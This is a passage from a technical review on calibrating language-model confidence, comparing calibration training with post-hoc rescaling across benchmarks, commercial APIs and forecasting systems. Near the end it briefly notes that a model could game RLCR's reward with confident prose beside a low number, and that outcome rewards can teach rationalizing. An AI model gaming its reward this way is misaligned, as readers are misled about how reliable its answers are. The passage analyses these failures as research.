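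If training improves ranking as well as calibration, it matters whether the model has learned to recognize when its answers are true or only when it would give the same answer again. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish the two in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*.

They took ten open models and trained each one to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that it would give to the right option. They call this probability the model's accuracy on the question. They compared the trained confidence with the accuracy and also with the consistency of the model's answers:

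$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always gives the same answer. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01.

Before training, the confidence scores that the models wrote had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from a linear probe on the activations of a model with trained adapters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a probe instead of written scores.

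The adapted copy could no longer answer questions, so the original model still had to give the answers. This is post-hoc calibration with a second model, by the definition in the first section. It is still relevant to calibration training, which also uses marked answers to teach a network to predict its own correctness.

The results depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). There it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing, and it was often highly confident on the many questions where it nearly always chose the same wrong option.

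In both cases, the researchers had kept the test topics out of the training data. But the arithmetic topics were similar, differing mainly in difficulty, whereas a medical test topic such as ophthalmology could be unlike the others. To check whether this similarity was the cause, they tested every trained model on every question set. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on all the sets.

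The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The researchers measured the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to the most similar training questions. At greater distances, the trained confidence matched accuracy less closely and consistency more closely. During training, the models also learned to track consistency early and accuracy only later.

Yax and colleagues explain this by the information available to a model. The consistency of its answers can be measured on any question, so confidence based on consistency can be used in every subject. To do better, the model has to learn how often it is right on particular topics, which helps only on similar topics. If a model has learned a common falsehood as firmly as a truth, its activations may not distinguish the two.

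This limits what training can add on unfamiliar subjects. Consistency is a useful signal, especially for a model that usually knows the answers, but a developer can already measure it from option probabilities or repeated samples. A trained confidence that mainly tracks consistency would take less compute than sampling, but it would fail on the same questions, where the model repeats a mistake.

This may not extend to methods such as RLCR. The models in this experiment were small, did not reason, and had to predict their accuracy before answering. A confidence given after a written solution can also reflect errors in that solution, which is why CALIBER trains the two confidences separately.

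### Both routes on a new subject

Rescaling also has to work on tasks it wasn't fitted on. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 language models judge other models' answers by stating the probability that each was right. The answers covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. Afrin and Shihab then fitted corrections to these probabilities on one task and applied them to another, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

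Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on just 16 marked answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The comparison changes both the task used for fitting and the method, and Platt scaling has two constants to fit where temperature scaling has one. Each task also had only 40 answers, 24 of which were used to fit the old corrections, so part of the harm probably came from the small samples. Even so, fitting on a few marked answers from the new task worked better than reusing a correction from the old one.

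A developer can't reliably predict whether an old correction will fail on a new subject just by comparing the model's accuracy on the two subjects. Suppose that accuracy and average corrected confidence are both 80% on the old subject. If accuracy is 50% on the new one but average confidence falls only to 75%, the calibration error must be at least 0.25, the difference between them. If average confidence also falls to 50%, the error could still be large or zero. For example, half of the answers might have 75% confidence and half 25%. Accuracy would be 50% whether these groups were right 75% and 25% of the time or 25% and 75% of the time, but the error would be zero in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

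In practice, the difference in accuracy was a poor predictor of how badly a correction transferred. The correlation was 0.25 for answers from one model, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero, and 0.09 for answers from another. Afrin and Shihab also used the argument about averages to build a statistical test designed to reject a correction only when its error must be too large. Even with 1,024 marked answers, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure. It would be better to use the marked answers to fit a new correction.

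They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new subject using only marked answers from the old one and unmarked answers from the new one. For any method, there are two possible subjects that look identical without marks, and the method's calibration error is at least 0.25 on one or both of them. The same reasoning applies to a trained model, which also has no marks from the new subject. This is a worst case, and real subjects are often similar enough for some calibration to carry over.

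Igoe and colleagues measured how much carried over from training. They trained their classifier on two of the three biological fields and tested it on the one they had left out. The Brier scores on that field were:

| Field left out | Untrained Qwen3, no reasoning | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on genes | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
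| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on the other two fields helped, but almost entirely by correcting the overall level of the probabilities. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement that training on all three fields gave in the miscalibration part of the Brier score, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution, which measures how well the probabilities separate true hypotheses from false ones. In two of the three fields, the transferred model did worse than assigning 50% to every hypothesis. The calibration that transferred may also have been easier than usual to learn because half of the hypotheses in every field were true, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge.

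Rescaling with marked answers from the new field did better than training without them. In the first two fields of the table, every untrained model had a better Brier score after Platt scaling than the transferred classifier. The rescaled models scored at most 0.245 for drug effects and 0.209 for the genes that cancer cells need.

Training can do better when neither route has marked answers from the new subject. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues described earlier, a temperature fitted on general instructions barely lowered the four models' average ECE on exam questions, from 0.171 to 0.170, while training with their method, CALM, lowered it to 0.078. With exam questions to fit on, temperature scaling did better than CALM (0.042 against 0.138). Jin and colleagues suggest that a temperature transfers badly because a single number is too simple, because the model's weights stay fixed,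 and because the fit depends too closely on the marked answers. That dependence is also why temperature scaling works so well when the marked answers come from the right subject.

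## What does each route require, and what does it leave unchanged?

When training and post-hoc calibration produce similar calibration, the choice between them can depend on their practical requirements. The table separates two kinds of post-hoc calibration because rescaling a score with a formula requires much less than using a probe or a grading model.

| | Rescaling a score | Probe or grading model | Calibration training |
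|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answering model | Any confidence score, even one written as text | Activations for a probe, text for a grader | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Marked answers | A few hundred for each kind of question | Usually thousands | Thousands to 100,000 |
| Computation before use | Almost none | Training a classifier or a small language model | Fine-tuning the answering model |
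| Extra computation per answer | None for the formula itself | Very little for a probe, a second model's work for a grader | A few tokens for a number, more for a written analysis |
| Risk to accuracy and other abilities | None | None, if it only grades | Accuracy can fall, sometimes a lot |
| Checking and undoing | Test the confidence; delete the formula | Test the confidence; switch off the second model | Test everything the model does; restore the old weights |
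| After a model update | Mark new answers and refit | Mark new answers and usually retrain | Train the new model |

### What commercial services allow

A developer who runs an open-weight model has every kind of access in the table. Commercial services offer less, and token probabilities have become harder to get. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists them among the features to remove from any request in which the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning, which keeps the probabilities available but loses any accuracy that reasoning would have added. The temperature setting is also unavailable during reasoning, so developers who sample repeated answers can't control how much they vary.

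Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), then withdrew them. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug, the reply was that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, ignores requests for token probabilities and returns one answer per call, so ten samples take ten calls (*OpenAI SDK compatibility*).

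When a service returns only a model's text, confidence has to come from that text, either as a number the model states or as the agreement among several answers. Both can be rescaled, and a grader that reads the answer also works. Probes, per-token temperatures and DACA's comparison with a base model all need access that these services don't give.

Fine-tuning is available for some commercial models. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Google Cloud offers supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models. For reinforcement learning, the customer can write the reward as a short Python program that returns a score between −1 and 1. RLCR's reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty, falls in that range, so a developer could in principle run RLCR on a Gemini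 model without seeing its weights. Amazon Bedrock customers can also write their own reward code for two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026).

### How many marked answers a correction needs

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and its true accuracy is 70%. The simplest correction replaces the 90% with the share of n marked answers that were right. That share varies by luck, with a standard error of

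$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

| Marked answers | Standard error | Where the corrected confidence will fall, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.065 | 57% to 83% |
| 200 | 0.032 | 64% to 76% |
| 320 | 0.026 | 65% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 67% to 73% |

Fifty answers are enough to show that 90% is too high, and a correction based on them would usually remove most of the error. But halving the remaining error takes four times as many answers. A real model also uses more than one level of confidence. Platt scaling fits its two constants to all the answers together, so a few hundred may be enough. Histogram binning needs a few hundred in every bin to estimate that bin's accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

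Correcting confidence scores separately for each subject requires marking more answers. For the 57 subjects of MMLU, 50 answers per subject means marking 2,850, and 1,000 per subject means marking 57,000. With only 50 per subject, the corrections can make the confidence scores less accurate. If the model's accuracy were exactly 70% in every subject, chance alone would typically spread the 57 accuracy estimates from about 55% to 85%. The developer would build these false differences into the confidence scores, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. A single correction based on all 2,850 answers would have a standard error below 1 percentage point.

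The choice depends on how much accuracy really differs between subjects. The overall figure is on average the better estimate for a subject whose true accuracy is within 6.5 points of it, and beyond that the subject's own 50 answers give a better estimate. A weighted average of the two is more accurate than either. When subjects typically differ from the overall figure by 5 points, the best weight for the subject's own result is about 37%. The typical error is then 4 points, compared with 6.5 for the subject's own result and 5 for the overall figure.

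### Running costs, risks and updates

A rescaling formula takes no noticeable computation, but producing the score it rescales might, especially if the score comes from repeated samples. Calibration training moves the expense to the start. In the financial test described earlier, ten extra samples cost about $6.30 per question. At that price, a training run that cost $5,000 (an invented figure) and made the samples unnecessary would pay for itself after about 800 questions. If the alternative is rescaling a number the model states, there are no sampling costs to save, so training could pay for itself only if it also improved the ranking.

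Rescaling can't change an answer, so a bad formula damages only the confidence. A plot of accuracy against confidence on new marked answers will show this. After calibration training, a developer has to run the same test and also check abilities that the training data didn't cover, because CALM reduced such abilities in one model. Detecting a problem is harder than undoing either change, which is easy if the developer has kept the original weights or trained a low-rank adapter that can be removed.

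Models are replaced often. OpenAI will shut down the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months later, and when a model shuts down, so do its fine-tuned versions. A customer who loses a fine-tuned model after January 6, 2027 won't be able to train a replacement through the self-serve platform. A rescaling formula also has to be refitted, because a correction that suits one model can be badly wrong for the next. The developer can reuse the questions but must mark the new model's answers. A program with an answer key can do this in minutes. If a specialist needs five minutes per answer, marking 320 answers takes about 27 hours for each new model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, which is enough time for that much marking.

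### Forecasting, where developers have tried both

Developers have used both routes to improve forecasts of elections, prices and other world events. They can score these forecasts against what happened, without paying an expert, but the outcome may not be known for months. Most training therefore uses questions whose outcomes are already known, and developers have to keep those outcomes from the model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may already be in a model's pretraining data.

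#### Correcting the forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the investment firm Bridgewater took the post-hoc route. Ten agents search the news independently, and each estimates the probability of an event. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. It replaces the average of the ten forecasts with its own only if it is highly confident in the change. The last step is Platt scaling with a slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no intercept. This pushes forecasts away from 50%, so that 60% becomes 67% and 80% becomes 92%.

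The correction goes in the opposite direction to most of those described so far because the forecasts were too cautious. Chat models are usually overconfident about their own answers, but these agents hedged about the future, and changing the prompt did little to help. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the Brier scores were:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1140 |
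| Platt scaling, fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Median of superforecasters | 0.1110 |

The system's score is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The fixed slope came from earlier research on combining forecasts, so it needed no marked forecasts. It did almost as well as a slope fitted on the same benchmark and better than one fitted on other questions. Some of the gain may come from the supervisor, though, since a plain average of the ten forecasts also scored 0.1140 and the supervisor without Platt scaling scored 0.1125.

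A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that Platt scaling could make forecasts worse. It raised the Brier score by 1.7% for GPT-5.1 with access to news, tested on newer ForecastBench questions. One possible reason is that newer models hedge less. Another is that the earlier system applied the correction to the average of ten forecasts, and averaging itself makes forecasts more cautious. If one agent finds a decisive article and forecasts 90% while another misses it and forecasts 50%, the average is 70%, although the evidence supports 90%. A single forecast doesn't have this problem, so pushing it towards 0% or 100% can overshoot. Either way, the correction needs retesting whenever the model or the system around it changes.

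Yuan and colleagues had more success with a second model that revises forecasts of related events together. Such forecasts often contradict each other. A model might give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. For each question, the researchers generated several related ones and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the group's forecasts and reasoning together and give a new probability for each question. Its training loss combined the Brier score with penalties for contradictions and for moving far from the original forecasts.

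A second model, trained to work from GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, or by 9.3%, and reduced the measures of contradiction by 82% to 90%. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered the Brier score by 6.6%. When the second model was given the probabilities without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the useful information was in the text rather than in the numbers that a rescaling formula would use. The method is post-hoc calibration, since GPT-5.1's weights don't change, but it requires training a model and making many extra forecasts per question. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, and the second model will then need forecasts and reasoning from a different system.

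#### Training the forecaster

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained the forecasting model itself, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training data were 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw each question only once, in order of date, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes. They tested it on 1,265 later questions:

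| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model, before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model better than o1, then a leading model, though still much worse than the market. (ForecastBench uses different questions, so its scores aren't comparable with these.) Rescaling alone probably couldn't have improved the score as much. If the untrained model's confidence was off by about 0.089 at every level, miscalibration contributed only 0.089², or 0.008, to its Brier score. A perfect rescaling would then have lowered the score from 0.215 to about 0.207. Most of the improvement must have come from better separating likely events from unlikely ones, partly by combining seven forecasts.

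The training was also fragile. With the standard version of GRPO, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question, so a very bad forecast is penalized little more than a slightly poor one, which removes much of the incentive to avoid extremes. Without that division, only 8% of the forecasts were that extreme, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and to write gibberish. The researchers had to add penalties for both, and some garbled phrases remained. A formula with one or two constants could not fail in any of these ways. The training ran on a machine with eight H100 processors.

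A 2026 successor trained a larger model to about the level of the best commercial ones. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b with a Brier reward on about 10,000 questions. This raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the log score, which is also a proper scoring rule, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded. The tournament score combines calibration with the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, and Mantic didn't report how the commercial models would have scored after rescaling.

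Generating questions automatically saves labour, but bad questions can make a model worse. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, made training questions from daily news for Qwen3 models. *Curating the Future*, a later paper on the same dataset, reports that training on the raw questions lowered performance and that they became useful only after careful selection. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the model instead researches live questions itself and is rewarded once the event has resolved. This prevents the outcome from leaking, but the reward still depends on one outcome per question. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward than a forecast of 10%, and training reinforces the reasoning behind the 90% forecast. These errors cancel out only over many questions. The survey on forecasting agents notes that such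 rewards can teach a model to rationalize outcomes.

### What the reader sees

Forecasts can be used as numbers alone, but most answers are text. Post-hoc calibration changes the number attached to an answer, not its wording. A paragraph that states a wrong date as fact will sound just as certain with "40%" printed beside it. If the developer uses the score internally and doesn't display it, readers see no sign of doubt at all.

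Calibration training doesn't necessarily change the wording of answers either. RLCR rewards a correct answer and an accurate stated confidence, so a model could earn the full reward with a confident explanation followed by "confidence: 40%". CREDO reads its confidence from two reserved tokens that the user never sees. The wording is likely to change in a useful way only if the training objective depends on it.

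Wording affects how much people trust an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compares models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers, and defines two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely readers' confidence does. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model has 60% confidence in a set of answers and gets 60% right, it is calibrated on those answers, but readers who believe 85% are right after reading its explanations are overconfident.

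People in the experiments overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence score, both gaps narrowed. A developer can therefore get some of this benefit without training, by using the score to choose or rewrite the text. But rewriting can introduce errors, and the explanation is only as informative as the score behind it. The experiments varied the wording and not a number printed next to it, so they don't show whether people would follow the wording or the number if the two disagreed.

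#### Answers with many claims

A single score is also hard to interpret when an answer makes many claims. If a paragraph makes nine claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Both numbers are calibrated, 90% for each claim and 39% for the whole paragraph. A reader who sees 39% might discard a paragraph in which about eight of the nine claims are right, and neither number shows which claim to check. Scoring each claim separately, as LITCAB does for biographies, would help, but fitting a correction would then require someone to label each claim as right or wrong.

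Band and colleagues took the training route in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They call a long answer linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a biography might include "I'm about 40% sure that she was born in Lyon". A reader asked where she was born should then give Lyon a probability of about 40%, and statements made with that confidence should be right about 40% of the time.

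The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on long answers that contained such phrases. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote an answer, a second model played the reader and used the text to forecast the answers to related questions, and the reward depended on how good those forecasts were. The training objective therefore covers the wording, because a confident falsehood leads the reader to a bad forecast and lowers the reward. Simulated readers made the training practical, since reinforcement learning needs far more forecasts than people could supply.

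The trained model's answers led to better-calibrated forecasts than answers from models fine-tuned for factual accuracy, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and, without further training, to biographies, where claims throughout the text were calibrated. Because the model was trained to inform simulated readers, it might have learned phrases that only another model would interpret correctly. Band and colleagues therefore also tested it with people, and their forecasts became better calibrated too.
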